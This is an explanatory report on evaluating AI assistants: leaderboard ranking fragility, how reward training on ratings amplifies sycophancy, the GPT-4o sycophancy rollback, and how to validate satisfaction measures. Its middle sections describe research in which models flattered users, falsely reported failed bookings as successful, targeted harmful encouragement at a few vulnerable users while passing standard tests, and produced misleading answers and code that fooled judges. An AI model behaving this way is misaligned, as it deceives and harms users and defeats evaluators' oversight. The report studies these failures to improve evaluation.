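When two models are close, a handful of votes can decide which ranks higher, even if nobody is manipulating the vote. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two put GPT-4-1106-preview in first place instead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

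In the two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a vote affects a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 90 percent chance of winning and loses, that difference is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for losing to an equal. Removing an upset therefore changes the score more than removing an ordinary defeat.

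Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding votes, reversing them and removing whole models. The table shows how many chosen votes were enough to change first place:

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
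| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five removals, rather than two, to change the leader in the same Arena data. Both teams used approximate searches, so even smaller sets of removals might change the leader.

The basketball games undoubtedly measured something real, yet 17 of nearly 110,000 could decide which team came first. A few votes could change the top rank on Arena because its top two models were almost tied. Votes removed at random would rarely include the few that matter most, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes barely affected the overall order.

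They also tested how hard it was to swap two neighbouring models at a chosen place in each ranking. On average, moving the lower model ahead by more than the uncertainty in both scores took about 13 times as many changes as just reversing their order. These results support treating nearly equal models as tied, but the fact that a few votes can swap first and second place is not a reason to dismiss large gaps.

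MT-bench was the most stable of these rankings. Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions may have helped. They found no consistent difference in stability between rankings based on human votes and those based on LLM judges. They suggest asking voters how confident they are and filtering out uninformative prompts.

### Faulty rankings and faulty judgements

Some of these problems come from how a leaderboard collects and combines votes, not from people's judgements of AI systems. Even if every voter could spot factual errors and ignored flattery and formatting, a company could still publish the luckiest of 27 scores or attach a good score to the wrong model, and extra models could still change the order. A ranking based on exam results could have the same faults if it used the same procedures.

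Suppose each company enters one model, releases that same model, and receives millions of honest votes. The ranking would be precise and hard to manipulate, but voters could still prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Better statistics can't fix that problem, but Arena's factuality scores address it by checking the claims in the answers.

The Maverick case may involve both kinds of fault. Testing the public version corrected the ranking but did not explain why voters had liked the experimental version so much. They might have been responding to clearer answers or only to a more appealing style. Finding out would require checking whether the winning answers were also more accurate or useful.

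The library would avoid most of the ranking faults if it ran its own blind, randomised trial and tested the assistants exactly as their makers sell them.

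## What happens when AI systems are trained to earn good ratings

A library can use a fair trial to find out which assistant its patrons prefer, but the developers may have trained that assistant to earn good ratings. A bias in the ratings can then change how the assistant treats everyone, as well as distort the survey results.

### From clicks to rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

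People can't rate every answer in a training run, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. If raters compared pairs of answers, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, often using the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses to score models. If users only clicked a thumbs-up button, the reward model can estimate the chance that an answer will get a thumbs-up.

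Developers then look for answers with high predicted scores. In the simplest method, best-of-$N$, the model writes $N$ answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to train on. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse its standard form, which maximises

$$E[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

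The KL term measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away, so training raises the reward more. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$. If flattering answers tend to score higher, both methods make them more common, even though nobody asked for flattery.

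### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A rating that correlates with quality can describe existing answers fairly well. But training a system to earn high ratings favours whatever answers score best, including those that score well for reasons other than quality.

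Suppose an answer's rating is its quality $q$ plus its flattery $f$, where the two are independent and normally distributed with variances of 1 and 3. Ratings then correlate with quality at 0.5, which is higher than many of the correlations between ratings and outcomes in earlier sections.

Now a developer picks the best-rated of 16 answers. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, and the standard deviation of the ratings is $\sqrt{1+3} = 2$, so the rating rises by about 3.53. Quality and flattery contribute in proportion to their variances:

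$$\Delta q = \tfrac{1}{4}\times 3.53 = 0.88, \qquad \Delta f = \tfrac{3}{4}\times 3.53 = 2.65.$$

If flattery does some harm, so that the real benefit is $q - \tfrac{1}{2}f$, the benefit changes by $0.88 - 1.32 = -0.44$. Users are worse off, even though the developer sees a much higher rating and an expert who checked only quality would also report an improvement.

The result depends on how much the answers differ in flattery. Picking by rating raises the benefit only if the two are positively correlated, which here requires

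$$\text{Var}(q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(f) > 0.$$

If the variance of flattery were 1 instead of 3, the same procedure would raise the benefit by 0.62. A rating could therefore be a good training target while a model's tone hardly varies, but become a bad one as training produces new ways to please.

More optimisation can also change which behaviour becomes more common. Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimisation can make agreeing answers more common even when they score lower than corrections on average, if a few of them score extremely high.

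Researchers tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question containing a mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training with the same reward model can make a system more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others, which an average over all questions would hide.

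### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

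In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account on 2 May described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

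OpenAI called this an early assessment. Its account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the clicks, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed. Changes to the model's memory of users may also have contributed.

Before release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between answers and how they used the product. But counting thumbs-up clicks is a poor way to find out whether training on them has gone wrong. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose to trust the users' favourable response over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

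OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain updates early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests look good. This last commitment directly addresses the mistake, because it would let testers' doubts outweigh an update's popularity with users.

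In its first account, the company also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may help with flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction still measures how people experience the AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic AI over three weeks.

### Training on hearts

Meta has published results from training a model on real users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot could attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message, and did so for about 0.1 percent of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. The reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to earn hearts.

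They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users tried the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version with no weight on hearts, the 0.1 version received 9.7 percent more hearts and the 0.3 version received 28 percent more.

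The training lowered the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased, while safety fell by a similar amount in both versions. The paper's opening summary is too generous in describing both as maintained. The chatbot also became more positive and "bubbly", and too much optimisation led it to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing.

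If users normally give one heart per 1,000 messages, a 28 percent increase adds about three hearts per 10,000 messages, but the change in tone affects all 10,000. Most users never expressed a view, so the hearts can't show whether those users liked the change.

### Return visits as a target

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active one to two weeks later. If 20 percent of users would otherwise return, 8 percent higher odds would mean that about 21.3 percent return.

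People who already like a product may be more likely both to click the heart and to come back, so this link doesn't mean that earning more hearts will make people return. Han and colleagues adjusted for differences such as how many prompts people sent on their first day, but not for everything that might explain both hearts and retention. They also caution that retention is harder than hearts to predict from individual answers.

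Developers could instead train directly for retention, time spent or length of conversation. These measures have an advantage over ratings because people have to do something other than click a button. A company that needs to forecast revenue has good reason to track them. If people keep playing a game, that is also decent evidence that they enjoy it.

Return visits can be a misleading measure of how well an AI helps with a task. A patron who learns to fill in the tax form may never need the library's assistant again, while one whose form comes back with errors will need another session. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to an AI that had wrongly affirmed them, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' attachment grew as their enjoyment faded. A system trained to increase return visits could do so through both effects without helping anyone.

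### Manipulating the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what might happen if developers repeatedly trained a model on its users' approval. They used language models to play the users and to estimate how positively each user would rate a conversation. In each round, they trained Llama 3 8B to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated, then collected new ratings. The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

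| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking had worked |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
| Discussing politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

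These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

Not everyone rewards harmful encouragement, so in the conversations about harmful urges, Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most approval overall because it gives each group what it rewards. A high average rating could therefore hide serious harm to a few people.

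Standard tests often missed the change. Models trained on gameable feedback frequently scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference. The tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, and they call the setup for advice on harmful choices unrealistic. A real company would also see complaints and news reports, as OpenAI did within days, but it might take much longer to notice a problem that affected one user in fifty.

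### More convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could lead models to fool human evaluators. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. A separate reward model, trained either on Arena votes or on people's judgements of similar arguments, scored its responses. Another model wrote short programs and earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, a rule meant to imitate how people check code.

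The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, with bonuses for getting it right. Training hardly improved correctness, but people approved of the output more often. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, on items that the model got wrong both before and after training:

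| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

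In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the original study's code. It cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models were not given the passages. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

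Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent in the version based on Arena votes. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, though they clearly prevented the model from learning the task. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table.

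Wen and colleagues defended the setup in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argued that shortened inputs are common in training software and that people with little time can't check long passages either. This fairly describes some real evaluations, but the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice without mentioning the missing text. The study is now best read as evidence about training when neither the model nor the judge can check the answer. A patron asking for help with tax rules is in much the same position as that judge.

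### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on human preferences. Work from late 2026 gives them a smaller share of the blame.

At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human choices between answers. They used an LLM judge to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one slightly more often than the less agreeable one:

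| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Part of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap between "more" and "less" was 23.4 points among Arena's voters and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How evaluators choose and question raters may therefore matter a great deal. Optimisation could amplify even a small preference, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this on these data.

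*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. After learning from example answers, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was 11.7 points on agreement with users' opinions, after one model was trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

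These results don't rule out user ratings as a cause of sycophancy. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the comparisons isolated the effect of training on live users' clicks. Many of the example answers came from other language models, which may have picked up sycophancy from their own preference training. Yang and colleagues did find signs of sycophancy in people's preferences. In all three models, the answers people preferred activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the answers they rejected.

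Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of open models. Even the models trained only to predict text shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor. But when the user simply objected to an answer these models had already given, they mostly kept it. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than the model it started from. The library's assistant might have learned from ordinary text to accept a patron's mistaken premise, and from later training to back down when the patron complains.

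### What the remedies have achieved

Delaying feedback or giving evaluators more information is meant to make the ratings themselves more accurate. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rated an AI's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In simulations of three kinds of consultancy and in experiments with people, this produced more useful models than immediate feedback did, while satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on predicting consequences correctly, which is harder when they unfold over many steps. The library could avoid the simulation by asking patrons for a rating once the tax office has processed their forms, but it would have to wait a long time for the ratings.

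Better feedback doesn't need to remove flattery's influence completely. In the worked example, suppose informed raters give flattery a weight of $k$, so that the rating is $q + kf$. Picking the highest-rated answer then raises the benefit whenever

$$1 - \tfrac{3}{2}k > 0,$$

or $k$ is below two-thirds. With $k$ at one-third, picking the best of 16 raises the benefit by 0.76 instead of lowering it by 0.44.

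Separate rewards for accuracy work where someone can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead of simulated human approval, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. But Yang and colleagues found that opinion sycophancy increased after training on verifiable answers, which suggests that accuracy rewards don't prevent problems in behaviour they don't measure. The weight given to accuracy rewards also matters, as OpenAI found when new reward signals diluted its main one.

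Replacing human raters with an LLM judge doesn't by itself prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness guide rewarded answers that "validate [users'] views". They trained a small Llama model on each guide and, separately, on a guide promoting the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the supportive-sounding guides agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of answers, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites. The team had picked 20 values likely to cause this problem, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the small gap shows that a judge's instructions can teach sycophancy but not how often they do.

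Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing sycophancy directly by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that, with the right amount, this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops training from increasing such agreement. They cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling, but they haven't tested whether their own penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

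Such a penalty needs a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, or the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. It also only keeps sycophancy at its starting level, which Yang and colleagues' results suggest may already be high.

Williams and colleagues encountered the detection problem when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often reduced harm, but with the faulty booking tool, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. They also tried adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the data. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was under control.

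Limiting optimisation reduces the damage from a bad target but doesn't fix the target. In the worked example, picking the best of 4 answers instead of 16 reduces the loss of benefit from 0.44 to 0.26. Han and colleagues' milder version likewise gained fewer hearts and lost less helpfulness. They had also penalised movement away from the original model and picked from only four answers at a time, but too much weight on hearts still produced "Sending Love!"

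## How to test whether an experience measure is valid

Developers can test an experience measure before they use it to choose or train a system. The tests that take the least work come first, because a measure that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

### State the intended use

A library might want to claim that patrons enjoyed their sessions, or that they now understand tax forms better. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start from the claim and decide whether it is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something they can observe directly, such as the share of forms that are correct, while a construct is something they can only infer, such as understanding. The wider the gap between what they measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. A measure that can't support a broad claim may still support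 a narrower one.

The library could write, "We will choose between tax assistants by average satisfaction after one session, because the more satisfying assistant produces more correct forms." This claim would be wrong if the more satisfying assistant produced fewer correct forms. "We will monitor user experience" fails at this stage because no result could show it to be wrong.

### Check reliability

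Random error in either of two measures makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the rating and the outcome measure,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

If satisfaction and success have a true correlation of 0.6, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is $0.6\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.38. An evaluator who ignored this attenuation would underestimate how well satisfaction tracks success.

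Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for measurement error, but a rating that is barely related to the outcome will still show a weak correlation. Imai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between satisfaction and the quality of finished work. Even if both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.06. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If a friendly tone raises both a patron's satisfaction and their estimate of accuracy, the observed correlation may be too high.

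Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, reflects how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items correlate. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, the questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seemed had an average alpha of 0.93 across eight samples. But alpha for the three items about the participant's own contribution to the team ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 and fell below 0.7 in six of seven samples, so those items alone aren't a reliable basis for conclusions.

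A high alpha doesn't show that people would give the same answers tomorrow. To test that, the library could ask patrons to rate the same saved conversation twice, a few days apart.

A questionnaire also has to be reliable in its new use. *Mind the Style* (2026) measured satisfaction with chatbots using a 19-item questionnaire written for conversations between people. In its original validation, scores from the two halves of the questionnaire agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.97, but it may not be as reliable for conversations with chatbots. When participants in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) used a standard human personality questionnaire to describe chatbots, its reliability was poor and its items no longer formed interpretable groups.

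### Check that different questions measure different things

If a questionnaire scores satisfaction, trust and felt collaboration separately, evaluators need evidence that these are separate experiences. This is a question of discriminant validity, which means that a score can be distinguished from measures of different things. Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. For example, the satisfaction questionnaire used in *Mind the Style* had previously correlated at 0.64 to 0.87 with a scale on which people choose a face to show how they feel.

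The cooperation questionnaire had mixed results on discriminant validity. Its developers expected scores to correlate most strongly with impressions of a partner's competence and less strongly with warmth and usefulness. The average correlations fit that prediction, at 0.74 for competence, 0.57 for warmth and 0.53 for usefulness. But all three are high, and a general good or bad impression of the partner could account for much of each correlation. The usefulness questions were also fairly unreliable, with an alpha of about 0.7. Correcting for attenuation raises the usefulness correlation to about 0.66, so cooperativeness and usefulness are less distinct than they first appear.

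When participants rated human partners, their ratings of cooperativeness and competence correlated at 0.84. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to between about 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how reliable the competence ratings were. The two scores are therefore nearly interchangeable, and an evaluator who reported both as independent evidence would be counting one impression twice.

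For a sharper test, the library could run an experiment that slows down an assistant's replies without changing their content. Ratings of speed should fall, while ratings of accuracy should stay about the same. If both fall equally, patrons are probably answering both questions from a general impression.

The cooperation questionnaire distinguished between partners. Hanabi players gave a rule-based agent 3.7 out of 6 and an agent trained by reinforcement learning 2.4. They gave human partners 4.1, but they had learned which partners were human before answering. Knowing this may partly explain the small difference between the human partners and the rule-based agent, but it can't explain the larger one between the two artificial agents.

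### Check that questions mean the same to different groups

Suppose two groups of patrons are equally satisfied, but one group's language has a stronger word for "satisfied". That group will give lower marks. Measurement invariance means that people with the same experience tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of an answer $y$ from someone in group $g$ is

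$$y = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \epsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the person's satisfaction, $\lambda_g$ is how strongly the question responds to it, and $\tau_g$ is the answer expected when $\eta$ is zero. Researchers first check that the same questions belong together in every group, then that $\lambda_g$ is equal, then that $\tau_g$ is. Comparing the groups' averages requires all three.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) applied these checks to a questionnaire about trust in AI. The questionnaire passed every check across genders. Across nationalities, it passed the first two, but $\tau_g$ differed for some questions. A raw difference in average trust between two countries could therefore come partly from how people answer those questions.

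This failure matters less when evaluators compare two assistants within each country, because $\tau_g$ cancels in the difference. Reporting results by group, as HUMAINE does, is therefore safer than ranking the groups.

A questionnaire can also work differently for different systems, which is a worse problem for anyone choosing between them. *Measuring Successful Cooperation* tested whether one underlying quality could explain the answers about each of four chatbots. It explained them reasonably well for three chatbots but poorly for the one that added sources without being asked. Perhaps some participants saw the sources as help and others as interference. The poor fit is a reason to examine the individual questions before comparing that chatbot's average with the others', though it isn't a formal test of invariance.

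### Test against outcomes between systems

A rating can pass all these checks and still favour the worse system, as in the library's trial of two assistants. Counting satisfied and successful users shows how much a rating can miss. Suppose 100 people use each of two systems:

| | Satisfied users | Successes among them | Other users | Successes among them | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
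| System A | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 70% |
| System B | 80 | 52 (65%) | 20 | 8 (40%) | 60% |

Satisfied users succeed more often with both systems, and B satisfies more people. Yet B's users succeed less often overall.

If B's users had succeeded at the same rates as equally satisfied users of A, having 80 satisfied users instead of 50 would have raised successes from 70 to 76. In fact, only 60 succeeded. The difference between the systems therefore has two parts:

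$$60 - 70 = (76 - 70) + (60 - 76) = 6 - 16.$$

The first part is what an evaluator would predict from satisfaction. The second is the drop in success among equally satisfied users, which an evaluator can't detect from satisfaction.

A small trial can easily detect B's lead in satisfaction and miss A's lead in success. With 100 users per system, B's 30-point lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from −3 to 23 points. The evaluator would need about 350 users per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true ten-point difference in success.

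### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Using one makes trials shorter and cheaper. Estimates of the share of trials that use one as their main outcome range from 20 to 78 percent, depending on the disease and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*).

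The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs made these heartbeats less frequent. Researchers then gave 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack one of two such drugs or a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that those on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death of those on the placebo, and that the researchers stopped the trial early. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate (here, the frequency of irregular heartbeats) that is correlated with better outcomes, but makes the outcomes worse.

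In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, sets it out as four criteria:

1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the outcome.

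Here, switching from A to B is the treatment and satisfaction is the surrogate. The second and third criteria hold, but the first fails because B lowers success. The fourth appears to fail too, since B's users are 15 to 20 percentage points less likely to succeed than equally satisfied users of A.

The Prentice criteria are hard to apply. The fourth depends on not finding an effect, and a trial that is too small can easily miss a real one. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that meeting the criteria doesn't prove a causal link, because something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, patrons who already know the tax rules may be easier to satisfy and more likely to get the form right.

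*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For the two assistants, the conditions are that more satisfied users succeed more often, that B's users are at least as satisfied as A's, and that B's users succeed more often than equally satisfied users of A. The example meets only the first two. Evaluators can't check the third without measuring success, so they can't show from ratings alone that ratings are enough to compare the assistants.

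Evaluators can test an experience measure against long-term outcomes across many pairs of systems. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores a short-term measure on how well its changes correlate with changes in the long-term outcome, how often it picks the right winner, and how often it fails for particular groups of users. In 80 simulated trials based on advertising and video recommendation data, the combined score identified unreliable measures better than correlation alone. The same approach should work for satisfaction, but it takes many comparisons, because random guessing would pick the better system in at least eight of ten pairs about 5 percent of the time.

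Those comparisons need random assignment. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes a pilot in which an LLM judge gave AI sales agents higher marks than human ones for empathy and for finding out what customers needed, but human agents made all three sales. The researchers hand-picked a small number of conversations, so the result can't show whether the judge's marks were misleading or the two kinds of agent had faced different customers.

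The outcome measure also needs checking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4 percent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to (construct validity). Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Add flattery without adding competence

An evaluator can measure how much flattery raises a score by giving one group of users the ordinary assistant and another group the same answers with compliments added. The evaluator should keep the facts, hints and length the same, perhaps by replacing neutral filler with praise. Style control can't replace this experiment because it doesn't count compliments. Some users should also complete a questionnaire, such as the one by Rehani and colleagues, to check whether they notice the flattery.

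Suppose compliments alone raise average satisfaction from 4.0 to 4.3, while correcting the assistant's most common mistakes raises it to 4.1. A developer seeking a higher score would gain three times as much from flattery as from accuracy. If another assistant leads by 0.2 points, flattery could account for the whole lead. The evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting 0.3 from that assistant's score, because the assistant may flatter people more or less than the test version did.

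Such a rise makes satisfaction weaker evidence that forms are correct, but it doesn't undermine satisfaction as a measure of how pleasant a session was. The evaluator should still measure outcomes in both groups, because encouragement might lead some people to work harder.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a similar experiment with empty explanations instead of flattery. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary couples and individuals to claim US Social Security pensions. During practice, a third of participants got useful explanations from an AI agent, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third got explanations that added nothing, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits", and the rest got none. Everyone then took a test without help.

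People given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for people given empty explanations and 2.87 for people given none. Yet satisfaction with the agent was the same for both kinds of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so the rating failed to distinguish useful help from empty explanations. There was no sign that people given empty explanations were more satisfied with the practice session than people given none.

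Satisfaction with the practice session shows why comparing users with one another isn't enough to validate a measure. More satisfied people tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), but average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants had already seen their test results when they rated their satisfaction, so they may have been rating their own performance. With 63 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest difference between the explanations.

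### Ask again after a delay and after the result

A second rating a few weeks later shows whether an assistant's appeal lasts. A third, after users learn whether its answer was right, shows whether they would have judged it differently with better information. The two later ratings should be separate. If the library asks patrons again only after the tax office has replied, it can't tell whether their opinion changed because of the reply or because time had passed.

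*RLHS* shows how much the result can matter. In its study with people, 200 participants shopped for products with help from one of two chatbots. Developers had trained one on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again:

| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the result | Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
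|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. An evaluator who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to avoid the harmful chatbot.

A rating fails this test if users rank two systems differently once they know the results, or if a large difference between the systems appears only then. The later rating isn't always fairer, because someone may blame an assistant for good advice that turned out badly by chance. Evaluators should therefore still measure the outcome itself.

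### A plan for one tutoring assistant

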